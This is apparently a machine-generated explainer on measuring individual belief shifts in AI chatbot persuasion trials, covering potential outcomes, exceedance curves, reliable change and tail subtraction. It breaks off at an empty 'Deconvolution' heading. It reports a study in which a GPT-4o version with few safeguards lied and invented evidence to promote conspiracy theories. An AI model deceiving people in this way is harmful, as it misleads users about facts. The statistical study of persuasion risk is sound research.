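# Detecting large individual belief shifts hidden beneath small average persuasion effects

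## How one average can describe very different patterns of change

A persuasion experiment measures how much a message or conversation changes what people think. In recent years, researchers have run many such experiments in which AI chatbots argue about topics such as tax policy, immigration and presidential candidates. Most of these experiments report one main number, the average change in opinion, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. In the large studies of 2025 and 2026, this average mostly falls between 3 and 14 points.

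An average change of 3 points could mean that everyone who talked with the chatbot shifted a little, or that a few people changed their minds almost completely while the rest did not move at all. The design of the usual experiment does not let researchers tell which of these happened.

### The standard trial

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, and its procedure is fairly typical of the other studies. Participants came from Prolific, a paid survey website. Each rated their agreement with a few statements about one political issue on a 0–100 scale. A computer then randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a fixed position or to join a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on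 average. Afterwards everyone answered the same attitude questions again. The researchers reported the treated group's mean second rating minus the control group's.

In some trials the control group also chats with an AI, but about an unrelated topic. This comparison is stricter because the groups differ only in whether the AI tries to persuade them on the issue.

Random assignment gives the two groups about the same share of stubborn people, people who already agree, and people who will change their rating for no reason. If the average ratings differ after the conversation by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference. The first rating mainly makes the estimate more precise, because it is by far the best predictor of a person's final rating.

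The difference between a person's first and second ratings reflects more than the chatbot's effect on that person. People reconsider when they see a question twice, or guess what the researchers hope to find. They also give slightly different answers to the same question on different occasions, which is called response noise. The trial needs a control group because that group's ratings change for these reasons too.

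### Two outcomes, one of them missing

Statisticians describe the difficulty with the idea of potential outcomes. Every participant $i$ has two possible second ratings: $Y_i(1)$, the rating after the persuasive conversation, and $Y_i(0)$, the rating without it. The individual effect is the difference between them:

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

If someone would answer 70 after the persuasive conversation and 55 after an unrelated one, the effect on that person is 15 points. But the person has only one of these conversations, so only one of the two answers can be observed. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) treats this as a missing data problem. *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the main frameworks in the field, calls the outcome that happened "factual" and the one that did not "counterfactual".

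Giving the same person both conversations, one after the other, does not fully solve this problem. Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) point out in *Causal quartets* that the order then matters, because the person has already had the first conversation when they begin the second.

The average treatment effect escapes the problem through a piece of arithmetic. The mean of the individual effects equals the mean of all the $Y_i(1)$ minus the mean of all the $Y_i(0)$:

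$$\text{ATE} = \text{mean}(\tau_i) = \text{mean}(Y_i(1)) - \text{mean}(Y_i(0))$$

A trial can estimate the average effect without observing both outcomes in any one person. The treated group gives an estimate of the mean outcome with treatment, and the control group gives an estimate of the mean outcome without it. The difference between the two means equals the average individual effect. This method does not work for most other quantities a researcher might want. For example, the share of people whose individual effect exceeds 20 points is not the difference between any two shares that the trial can measure.

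### Three populations with the same average

Suppose a trial finds an average treatment effect of 3 points. Here are three populations that would produce it.

| | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | everyone moves +3 | 5% move +60, 95% do not move | 60% move +13, 40% move −12 |
| Average | 3 | 0.05 × 60 = 3 | 0.6 × 13 − 0.4 × 12 = 3 |
| Median individual effect | +3 | 0 | +13 |
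| Share who move 10 points or more, either way | none | 5% | everyone |
| Share who move away from the chatbot's position | none | none | 40% |

Gelman and colleagues make the same point with graphs. They draw several patterns of individual effects that all average 0.1, including a constant effect (as in population A), an effect that varies widely in both directions (C), and an effect that is usually zero but occasionally large (B). Population B has a strongly affected minority, meaning a small share of people whose individual effects are many times the average. If researchers compared only the means, even a trial with a million participants would not reveal this minority, but would only estimate the average of 3 very precisely.

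The three populations differ less in their effect on an election than one might expect. Suppose the scale runs from one candidate at 0 to the other at 100, everyone votes for the nearer candidate, and people are spread evenly along the scale. For now, this ignores people too close to the ends to move the full distance. In A, the voters who start less than 3 points short of the middle cross it, which is 3 in every 100. In C, 7.8 in 100 cross towards the chatbot's candidate and 4.8 cross the other way, so the candidate gains 3 on balance. The result for B doesn't depend on how people are spread. Anyone who rises by 60 points must start at 40 or below and finish at 60 or above, so all 5 in 100 who do so switch their vote. If the electorate is polarized and few people are near the middle, A changes almost no votes, while B still changes 5 in 100.

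Any of these gains could decide a close race. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, and note that even this can matter a great deal in a tight race. So someone who cares only about who wins can learn much of what they need from averages, at least if they also know how many voters are near the middle.

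Participants in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release for one of the studies, but that leaves open how much change they agreed to. In population A, a consent form that warned of a shift of about 3 points would be accurate for everyone who signed it. In population B it would be accurate for nobody, because most people would not change and one in twenty would reverse their opinion. A reasonable person might well accept the first risk and refuse the second, just as patients want to know about a rare and serious side effect even when the average patient does fine. In population C, the form would give the wrong direction of change for four people in ten.

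Much the same goes for harm. If the belief is about whether to keep taking a prescribed medicine, a 3-point shift will change few people's decisions, although it may still add up across a whole country. *Estimating the number needed to treat from continuous outcomes* makes a similar point about blood pressure, where a 5 mm Hg change may matter for a population but hardly at all for one patient. A 60-point shift could make someone stop the medicine. If an ill-intentioned operator could work out in advance who belongs to the 5%, the average would badly understate the chatbot's potential effect on the people it targets. Population C is troubling for another reason, since a chatbot that argued for taking the medicine would push 40% of its listeners away from it.

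Medical researchers have long worried about this problem. The US drug regulator's draft *Guidance for industry* on patient-reported outcomes warns that a treatment with a very small mean effect may still produce a meaningful change in the modest fraction of people who respond to it. It recommends looking at the distribution of responses in each group. A chatbot safety test that set a limit only on the average effect would give A, B and C the same result.

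### The averages reported in 2025 and 2026

The table gives the main results. The last two columns belong together, because the studies did not all compare the same things.

| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Average difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 19 AI models, 707 issues | 76,977 | persuasive chatbot against no persuasive conversation | 9.4 |
| US presidential election | 2,306 | pro-Trump against pro-Harris chatbot | 2.9 |
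| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | pro-Poilievre against pro-Carney chatbot | 10.0 |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | pro-Nawrocki against pro-Trzaskowski chatbot | 9.9 |
| UK, AI against expert human persuaders | 6,923 over four experiments | persuasive chatbot against unrelated chat | 13.9 |

The 9.4 points in the first row is an average over many versions of the treatment. The effect was 8.3 points when the chatbot was told only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 when it was told to supply facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues also used a machine-learning model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, and the effect in those was 15.9 points. For GPT-4o, one of the models tested, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

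*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports the three election results. In each comparison, both groups talked with a persuasive chatbot, but the two chatbots argued for opposing candidates. The US figure of 2.9 points is therefore the difference between two groups that were persuaded in opposite directions. If both chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved its group by about 1.4 points. The Canadian and Polish figures are for chatbots that were free to use facts. When the chatbots were told to avoid facts, the difference shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland.

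The last row is from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paid people to compete with the AI at changing strangers' minds by text. Ordinary online workers shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition by 8.3. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied its replies to their own past conversations, they reached 9.7, still about 4 points short of the AI.

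Months later the researchers asked participants in the attitude experiments for new ratings, and 2,782 of them replied. For their conversations, the AI's average effect had by then fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. These averages are consistent with everyone keeping a seventh of their shift, but also with one person in seven keeping all of it while the others went back to where they had started. The two patterns would be very different findings about how lasting AI persuasion is.

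### Why "one voter in N" does not follow from a shift in means

News reports often turn such results into a number of people. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, wrote that roughly 1 in 10 voters in Canada and Poland, and 1 in 25 in the US, went from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. David Rand, a senior author of the study, explained in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that these figures come from a separate question about how people would vote if the election were held that day, and added that intentions are not votes. The 10-point shift in Canada is therefore a different measurement from the 1 in 10 voters there, although the numbers look alike. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reported that the chatbots in the same US trial seldom changed how people planned to vote,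 which is compatible with the 1 in 25 figure.

Medicine has a standard "one in N" figure, the number needed to treat, which *Illustrating risk difference and number needed to treat* defines as one divided by the difference between two proportions. If 60% of treated patients recover and 40% of the others do, the difference is 20%, and doctors must treat five people for one extra recovery. The calculation needs a yes-or-no outcome, so researchers must first split a rating from 0 to 100 at a cut point. The result then depends on the cut point and on how many people are near it. This is why population A gave 3 switches in 100 when voters were spread evenly and almost none when they were polarized.

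A yes-or-no question such as vote choice removes this difficulty, but the difference between two proportions is still a net figure, the share of people won over minus the share driven off. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. Out of 1,000 patients, it may have saved 250 and harmed none, or saved 350 and killed 100. The measured effect would be 25 points in both cases. In population C, with the evenly spread voters from before, about one in eight people (12.6 in 100) change sides, but the net gain of 3 in 100 would make it look as if only one in 33 had.

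The US trial shows how much the estimate of change depends on the method. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.06 percentage points more likely to choose Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one. The corresponding difference for choosing Trump was 2.22 points. These net differences equal about one person in 33 and one in 45, not one in 25. Rand, however, spoke of respondents who switched, which is a before-and-after change. Some people would change their answer even without persuasion, so one would have to subtract the switchers in a group that nobody tried to persuade. The election comparisons don't include such a group because they set one persuasive chatbot against another.

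The same caution applies to a result from the 2026 comparison with human experts. Of the people who at first opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with different kinds of human persuader. This is good evidence that the AI was better at winning opponents' support. It does not mean that the AI converted 48% of them, because some would have crossed the midpoint after an unrelated chat, and because a move from 49 to 51 counts as much as one from 5 to 95.

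A net figure is enough for some purposes. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated that persuasion by chatbot costs 48 to 74 dollars per persuaded voter, compared with 100 dollars for traditional campaign methods. A campaign can budget with this estimate, since an extra vote is worth the same to it however it was gained. But a "persuaded voter" in this calculation is a net vote rather than a person who changed their mind. In population C, the campaign would pay for 3 net votes per 100 people, and the cost per persuaded voter would not reflect that it had also turned 4.8 of those people against its candidate.

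Shifts on an attitude scale also don't translate into action at a fixed rate. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions after a conversation with an AI. In the second of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers found no sign that the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Of those eight strategies, supplying information about the issue changed attitudes most but was the least effective at getting people to sign.

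## Reading the distribution of before-and-after change

Most persuasion trials record each person's rating before and after the conversation, so researchers can plot the individual changes as well as average them. These changes include response noise as well as the chatbot's effect, but a plot can still make some patterns of belief change look much less likely than others, which the average alone can't do.

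### From ratings to a curve

Suppose ten people rate a claim from 0 to 100, talk with a chatbot that argues for it, and rate it again.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 45 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 35 |
| After | 50 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 65 | 50 | 75 | 20 | 100 | 65 |
| Change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +5 | +5 | −5 | −10 | +5 | +30 |

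The average change is +3, though nobody changed by 3. A histogram shows how many people changed by each amount. Here, its tallest bar is at zero, with a few short bars nearby and one person far out at +30. Zero needs its own bar because a bar covering 0 to 9 would combine the four people who didn't move with the three who moved a little.

An exceedance curve presents the same data as a running share. For each size of change $c$, it gives the share of people who moved at least that far towards the chatbot's position:

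$$S(c) = \frac{\text{number of people with change} \ge c}{\text{number of people}}$$

In the example, $S(5)$ is 40%, and $S(10)$ and $S(30)$ are both 10%. The curve is flat between 10 and 30 because nobody's change fell in that range. Medical statisticians use a closely related curve, the cumulative distribution. Cappelleri (2013), in *Interpretation of Patient-Reported Outcomes*, presents it as an alternative or supplement to counting the patients who pass one fixed cutoff. With the whole curve, readers can apply whatever cutoff matters to them.

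The average is also in the curve, as an area. It equals the area under the curve to the right of zero, minus the corresponding area for people who moved the other way:

$$\text{average change} = \int_0^{\infty} S(c)\,dc \;-\; \int_{-\infty}^{0} \big(1 - S(c)\big)\,dc$$

Without noise, the curve for population A from the previous section stays at 100% up to 3 points and then drops to zero, so its area is 3. Population B's curve stays at 5% up to 60 points, which also gives an area of 3. For population C, the area on the right is 60% × 13, or 7.8, and the area to subtract is 40% × 12, or 4.8, leaving 3. All three populations have the same average change, but their curves are clearly different.

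Real data are messier than this, and several features of a plot are easy to misread.

A spike at zero may consist of people whose beliefs the chatbot didn't change, or of people who remembered their first answer and repeated it. The survey's layout can also affect the size of the spike. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) marked each participant's first answer on the slider while they gave the second, and the two ratings were identical in 22% of cases. Without the mark, some of those people would probably have given a second rating a few points away by accident.

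A long tail may contain people who changed their minds, but also people who slipped with the mouse or misread which end of the scale meant "true". In a small trial, a handful of such errors can make up most of the tail, so the conversations behind the largest changes are worth reading.

Many people answer in multiples of 5 or 10, so their changes cluster on round numbers and the curve falls in steps. The share of people who changed by at least 40 points can differ noticeably from the share who changed by more than 40, which is one reason to choose the cutoff before seeing the data.

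The starting rating also limits how far a person can move. Someone who starts at $s$ can rise by at most $100 - s$ and fall by at most $s$. Person 9 went from 95 to 100, which is a small change in the histogram but was the largest possible increase. If most participants already agree with the chatbot, the tail will be short however persuasive the chatbot is.

### Promoting and debunking conspiracy theories

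The clearest published use of an exceedance curve for AI persuasion is in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. Only people whose rating was above 25 and below 75 took part. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. Participants could send up to ten messages.

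Study 1 had 1,092 people talk with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards and was allowed to lie and invent evidence. Belief in the conspiracy theory they discussed rose by 13.6 points on average when the chatbot promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot debunked it. The two averages did not differ significantly in size, so by this measure the chatbot spread conspiracy theories as effectively as it refuted them.

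The exceedance curves were less alike. Changes of at least 10 or 20 points were more common among people who heard the case for the theory. But 16% of those who heard the case against it changed by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it (8% in an earlier version of the paper). Costello and colleagues suggest that promotion persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to give up their belief more fully.

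To check whether the two curves differed by more than chance, they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. It takes the vertical gap between the curves at every size of change and keeps the largest one:

$$D = \max_c \left| S_1(c) - S_2(c) \right|$$

GraphPad's *Interpreting Results: Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test*, a help page for statistical software, explains the P value as how often the curves would be at least this far apart if both samples came from identical populations. A small P value means that the populations differ, whether in median, variability or shape.

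$D$ was 0.12 in Study 1, so at some cutoff the two shares differed by 12 percentage points. With about 546 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap above roughly 8 points only 5% of the time. At a cutoff of 40 points, the shares were 16% and 7%, a gap of 9 percentage points, so the largest gap must be at another cutoff. The test therefore supports the claim that the distributions differ, but not specifically that debunking has the longer tail.

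The researchers also compared the tails directly, using the two shares at 40 points, and again found a clear difference (P < 0.001). They label this analysis post hoc, meaning they chose it after seeing the data. Anyone who tries enough cutoffs will find one where the two curves look far apart. But this difference would remain significant after correcting for a dozen such attempts, so chance is probably not the main concern.

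The room on the scale matters more. Participants' starting ratings averaged about 55, so an average participant could fall by 55 points but rise by only 45. Nobody who started above 60 could rise by 40 points, and nobody who started below 40 could fall by 40. Costello and colleagues adjust their averages for the starting rating, but the curves use the raw changes. If 35% of participants began above 60 and 10% below 40, the 7% would be 11% of those who had room to rise that far, and the 16% would be 18% of those who had room to fall. With these invented numbers, the difference shrinks but remains. A fairer comparison would use only people who started between 40 and 60, since they could move 40 points either way.

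Showing that people "abandoned" their theory also requires their final ratings. A person who falls from 74 to 34 has moved 40 points but still gives the theory about a one-in-three chance.

Study 1 had no control arm without persuasion, unlike the 2024 conspiracy trial by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. As in the election trials, random assignment supports only the comparison between two persuaded groups. Their average changes differ by about 26 points, which is a solid estimate of the combined effect of the chatbot's promotion and debunking. The trial can't show how much each contributed, or how many of the 16% and the 7% would have moved that far without persuasion.

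Participants chose their own theories, and some theories are easier to refute than others, so the 16% in the tail may partly be people who chose weak theories rather than people who are unusually persuadable. Debunking lowered belief by an average of 26 points among people who chose a theory about the September 11 attacks, but by only 5.6 points, not statistically distinguishable from zero, among those who chose one about US election manipulation. Both groups were small, with 43 and 56 people across the two arms. With one conversation per person, there is no way to separate these two explanations.

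The later studies repeat the pattern only in part. Study 2 used the ordinary GPT-4o with 814 people, and the averages were again similar, at +11.9 for promotion and −12.9 for debunking. Costello and colleagues describe the exceedance curves as comparable in the two directions and do not mention a longer tail for debunking. In Study 3, with 818 people, they told the chatbot to use only accurate arguments. Debunking still worked (−11.2), but promotion dropped to +4.8 and its distribution shifted towards small changes. The current version of the paper adds a fourth study and reports that large changes again favoured debunking. This makes the tail in Study 1 harder to dismiss, but the researchers call only for more work on whether truth has an advantage in large belief changes.

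The +4.8 average in Study 3 also combines people who heard a case for their theory with people who heard a case against it. In about 15% of the conversations where the chatbot was supposed to promote the theory, it didn't really try, and often argued against it. Belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points on average. The chatbot had persuaded these people against the theory, but from the histogram alone they could be mistaken for people who resisted an argument in its favor and moved the other way.

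### One person's path from 49 to 99 to 10

Costello and colleagues also publish the conversation of one participant who was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. This person's rating rose from 49 to 99 after the chatbot argued for the theory. Like everyone in that group, they then learned that the AI had misled them and talked with a second chatbot that corrected the false claims. Their rating after the correction was 10.

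The case shows that such a swing in ratings can happen in a single sitting (sessions averaged 22 to 26 minutes). The transcript also makes the chatbot a plausible cause. The participant's messages move from mild concern to alarm and then to a call for everyone to "stand up", in step with what the chatbot was telling them, which a slip of the mouse would not explain.

We can't infer from this case how common such shifts are, because the researchers picked it as an illustration. Nor can we calculate the effect on this person, because nobody knows what they would have answered after an unrelated chat, although 99 seems unlikely. It is also unclear what a rating of 99 meant to them. A belief that falls by 89 points within minutes may have been a real conviction that good evidence overturned, or the person may have been reporting which side had argued better most recently. By the time of the last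 rating, an on-screen notice and a comprehension check had made clear which answer the researchers considered correct, so the person may have lowered their rating partly out of politeness.

This person's rating fell 39 points from start to finish, from 49 to 10, but its total movement along the way was 139 points. Participants who heard the promotional chatbot also ended Study 1 lower than they started, by about 6 points on average, and a trial that recorded only the first and last ratings would have missed the rise in between.

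### Net change and absolute change

Opposite movements cancel in an average of changes. One remedy is to ignore the direction and average the distances, which gives the mean absolute change:

$$\text{net change} = \text{mean}(d_i) \qquad \text{absolute change} = \text{mean}(|d_i|)$$

Here $d_i$ is person $i$'s before-and-after change. For the ten people in the table, the net change is 3 and the absolute change is 6.

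Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, needed the second measure because their chatbots had no side to argue. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned three quarters of them to explore their own views on a policy topic by talking with one of six AI models. The rest talked about travel. Among those who discussed policy, the mean absolute change on a 0–10 scale was 0.94 for questions about US politics and 1.30 for questions about how AI chatbots should behave. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

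On a 100-point scale, 0.94 becomes 9.4, which by coincidence is also the average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for chatbots instructed to persuade. Their effect, from the UK trial, is the net movement towards an assigned position after subtracting the control group's movement. The 0.94 includes movement in any direction, with no control group's movement subtracted.

Response noise mostly cancels out in a net change but adds up in an absolute one. If half the participants drift up a point for no reason and half drift down a point, the net change is 0 and the absolute change is 1. Absolute change is therefore above zero even when nobody was persuaded, and it means little without the same figure for a control group. Hewitt and colleagues report that views shifted significantly more in the policy discussions than in the travel chats, but they do not give the control group's absolute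 change in the text. The average absolute change also doesn't show whether a minority was strongly affected. An average of 0.94 could come from nearly everyone moving by one point or from about one answer in five moving by five.

The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, rose by about 0.1 after the conversations, so people ended slightly further apart. In earlier deliberative polls on the same questions, where citizens received balanced briefings and debated in groups, it fell by 0.13. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear, though they did not test this. The increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group (P = 0.07), so it may have little to do with the discussions.

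For each proposal, the supplement to Hewitt and colleagues' paper charts the shares of opponents, moderates and supporters before and after. These shares are also net figures, so people who move between groups in opposite directions cancel out. A table that sorts people by their positions both before and after would show how many moved in each direction.

### Switching sides and shifting in strength

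People can also change their minds by switching sides on a question or by becoming more or less sure of the side they are on. Wu and colleagues measured these two changes separately. Their 304 participants each judged 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, then read a short AI response and judged each statement again. They answered on a slider that could not be set to its midpoint of 50, so everyone had to take a side.

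Subtract 50 from each rating, so that $x$ runs from −50 to 50 and its sign gives the person's side. Let $a$ be +1 if the AI supports the statement and −1 if it opposes it. Then:

$$\text{belief switch} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{\text{after}} \cdot x_{\text{before}} < 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$\text{belief shift} = a \cdot (x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}})$$

Someone who goes from 95 to 55 after reading an opposing response has shifted by 40 points without switching. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 after a supportive one has switched with a shift of only 10. Wu and colleagues combined the two measures into five categories:

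| Category | What the participant did | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | crossed over to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Reinforcement | already agreed with the AI and became surer | 28.7% |
| Weakening | stayed on the opposing side but became less sure | 9.0% |
| Unchanged | gave the same rating | 22.1% |
| Deviation | moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

A count of switches would include the flips but miss the reinforcement and weakening, which together make up more than a third of responses. *Artificial Influence*, a study of 1,690 Americans with a false or unsupported belief, reports that 29% of participants switched to the accurate belief after talking with ChatGPT. That figure also doesn't show how far the other 71% moved.

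Whether a confident tone persuades people can also depend on how persuasion is measured. Very confident AI responses produced larger shifts than hesitant ones (13.2 points against 10.6), but not significantly more switches. Neutral responses produced both larger shifts (15.6 points) and more switches than hesitant ones. The distribution of shifts had two humps, with most shifts between 0 and 25 points and a smaller group near 50, where people had crossed to the AI's side.

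Many of the deviations that look like a backlash were misunderstandings of the AI's position. When Wu and colleagues sorted the responses by what participants thought that position was, deviations fell from 19.3% to 12.2%. The remaining deviations could include response noise, because the study had no comparison in which people rated a statement twice without reading anything in between.

The table also gives shares of responses rather than people. The AI opposed the participant's first answer in roughly 43% of cases, so about half of those cases ended in a flip. This could mean that every participant flipped about half the time, or that half of them always flipped and the rest never did. A large change is not necessarily worrying. In the factual task, the AI was always right and the share of correct answers rose from 63% to 80%, so many of the people who flipped had learned the right answer.

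## Telling real belief change from response noise

Someone whose rating rises by 40 points after talking with a chatbot may have changed their mind, or may have answered carelessly one of the two times. We can't tell which from two ratings alone. But a trial with a control group shows how often such jumps happen among people nobody tried to persuade.

The before-and-after change $d_i$ of person $i$ has these parts:

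$$\text{treated: } d_i = \tau_i + m + e_i \qquad\qquad \text{control: } d_i = m + e_i$$

As before, $\tau_i$ is the individual effect. The shift that both groups share is $m$, which could arise, for example, if people become a little less certain when they see a question again. Response noise is $e_i$, which is positive for some people, negative for others, and zero on average. Random assignment makes $m$ and the spread of the noise about equal in the two groups. Comparing means removes both $m$ and the noise, but the noise remains in a histogram and puts some people whose beliefs never moved in the tail.

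### How much ratings vary on their own

Test-retest reliability, written $r$, is the correlation between two ratings that the same people give when nothing has happened in between to change their minds. If $r$ is 0.8, then 80% of the variance in the ratings comes from lasting differences between people and 20% is noise. Blampied (2022), in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, explains the underlying model, in which every observed score is a true score plus an error. If the ratings have standard deviation $s$, the noise in one rating has standard deviation $s\sqrt{1-r}$. A change score contains the noise of two ratings, so without any persuasion its standard deviation is

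$$S_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

Ratings with a standard deviation of 25 and a reliability of 0.82 give $25 \times \sqrt{0.36}$, which is 15 points.

For conspiracy beliefs, some evidence on $r$ comes from *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often* (Williams, Ling and colleagues, 2024), a monthly survey of 498 Australians and New Zealanders over six months. About 91% of the variation in scores was between people rather than within the same person over time. However, each score was an average over ten theories, which cancels much of the noise. Earlier surveys that the paper reviews found correlations of 0.75 over four months and 0.78 over one week. The conspiracy trials use a single rating of a single statement, which is probably noisier than a ten-item average. On the other hand, people who rate a statement twice within half an hour may remember their first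 answer, which would make the two ratings more alike. The changes in a trial's own control group are therefore a better measure of its noise than reliability figures from other studies.

In the same survey, people with stronger conspiracy beliefs also varied more from month to month, perhaps partly because someone who strongly disagrees with everything can't score any lower. Using one noise figure for everybody is therefore a simplification. The survey also recorded lasting changes in belief without any chatbot. For each theory, a few people came to believe it and a similar number gave it up, so the average hardly moved.

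### What a control group removes

Many trials admit only people with high or extreme ratings. Some of those people gave a high rating because their noise happened to be positive that day, and their next rating will tend to be lower. This is regression to the mean. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, give a formula for the best estimate of a person's true score $T$ from the observed score $X$ and the group mean $M$:

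$$T = rX + (1-r)M$$

If a measure has a reliability of 0.82 and the group mean is 60, someone who answers 90 has an expected true score of 84.6. On average, such people will score 5.4 points lower the next time, even if they hear no arguments. A trial that admitted only people above 85 and had no control group would report this kind of drop as persuasion.

Careless answers matter more for the tail than for the average. Suppose 2% of participants pick both ratings at random. About 18% of them will show an increase of 40 points or more, which adds 0.36 percentage points to the share of large increases. In the example below, that almost doubles the control group's tail. This level of carelessness is plausible. In the first study of *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), about a fifth of the final sample did not follow an instruction embedded in a question about news sites, although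 they had passed the attention check that the researchers used for exclusions.

Random assignment distributes both problems about equally, so the control group's changes include them too. But participants who have just heard a chatbot argue against their theory can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and some may give it to be polite. Participants who chatted about cats and dogs have no such hint. The individual effect $\tau_i$ is a difference between two ratings, so it includes this politeness, and a control group with an unrelated chat can't remove it.

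### The reliable change index

Therapists have the same problem with individual patients, since a patient who scores better after treatment may only have had a good day. Jacobson and Truax divide the person's change by the standard deviation that noise alone would produce:

$$RC = \frac{x_{\text{after}} - x_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{diff}}}$$

The reliable change index (RC) divides a person's change in score by $S_{\text{diff}}$, the standard error of the difference between two scores. A change counts as reliable if its RC is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because noise alone would produce such a value less than 5% of the time. For example, a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 7.5 and a reliability of 0.80 has an $S_{\text{diff}}$ of 4.74. A patient whose score goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has an RC of 3.16, well above the threshold. *Reliable change criterion calculator* notes that the first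 version of the index, from 1984, left the square root of two out of the formula for $S_{\text{diff}}$. If the correct $S_{\text{diff}}$ is 15, this mistake lowers the threshold from 29 points to 21.

The index depends heavily on the reliability and standard deviation used to calculate it. Blampied stresses that a scale's measurement error varies with the sample and the setting. In the 2026 experiments, first ratings had a standard deviation of about 15, because people below the midpoint could not take part. That gives a threshold of 12 points with a reliability of 0.91 and 21 points with a reliability of 0.75. Both thresholds may be too low, because the reliabilities come from samples that included sceptics and so had a wider spread of ratings. Combining a reliability from a widely spread sample with the standard deviation of a narrow one understates the noise. Spread can also differ between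 the first and second ratings. *The standard error in the Jacobson and Truax Reliable Change Index* compares the usual formula with a version that allows for this. The choice of formula matters here because in one treated group of the 2026 experiments, the standard deviation rose from 15.6 before the conversation to 24.6 after it.

Even with the right threshold, a reliable change doesn't necessarily mean the chatbot had a large effect. Populations A, B and C from the first section all have an average effect of 3 points. If everyone also has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 15, the threshold is 29.4 points, and 2.5% of the control group rise that far by noise alone. The share is 3.9% in A, where everyone has an effect of 3. It is 7.3% in B, where 5% of people have an effect of 60, but the chatbot had no effect on a third of those who reach the threshold. It is 8.3% in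 C, where nobody has an effect above 13. Someone who counted reliable changers would therefore conclude that strongly affected people are more common in C than in B.

Even with a 5% error rate, a person who passes the test can have much less than a 95% chance of having really changed. In population B, a rise of exactly 30 points passes the test, but it is equally far from 0 and from 60, so it is equally likely for a person with no effect and for a person with the large one. The probability that this person had the large effect therefore stays at 5%, the share of the population with that effect. The probability is 43% for a rise of 40 points and 92% for a rise of 50.

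### Subtracting the control group's tail

Comparing whole groups is a better way to count how many people were strongly affected than classifying individuals. The table gives the shares who move at least 40 points, assuming the same noise, no common shift, and no limits at the ends of the scale.

| | Control | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise by 40 points or more | 0.4% | 0.7% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
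| The same, minus the control group's share | – | 0.3% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Individual effect of 40 points or more | – | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fall by 40 points or more | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

In population B, the subtraction gives 4.5%, close to the true 5%, because it removes the people whom noise alone would have pushed past the cutoff of 40. The estimate is a little low because noise also pulls some strongly affected people back below the cutoff.

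In C the subtraction gives 1.8%, but the true share is zero. The conversation did carry an additional 1.8% of people past 40 points, but it contributed only 13 points to each of them, and noise supplied the other 27 or more. Tail subtraction estimates the net increase in people who cross a line because of the conversation, a net figure like the vote shares in the first section. It does not estimate how many people had an individual effect that large.

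A higher cutoff can help distinguish A from B. At 20 points, the corrected shares are 3.7% in A, 4.5% in B and 10.8% in C, so A and B are almost impossible to tell apart. At 60 points, they are practically zero in A, 2.5% in B and 0.05% in C. A cutoff this far outside the noise misses half of B's strongly affected minority, but almost everyone it counts belongs to that minority. Only C has more people who fall by 40 points than the control group, which suggests that the conversation pushed some people away.

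### Deconvolution

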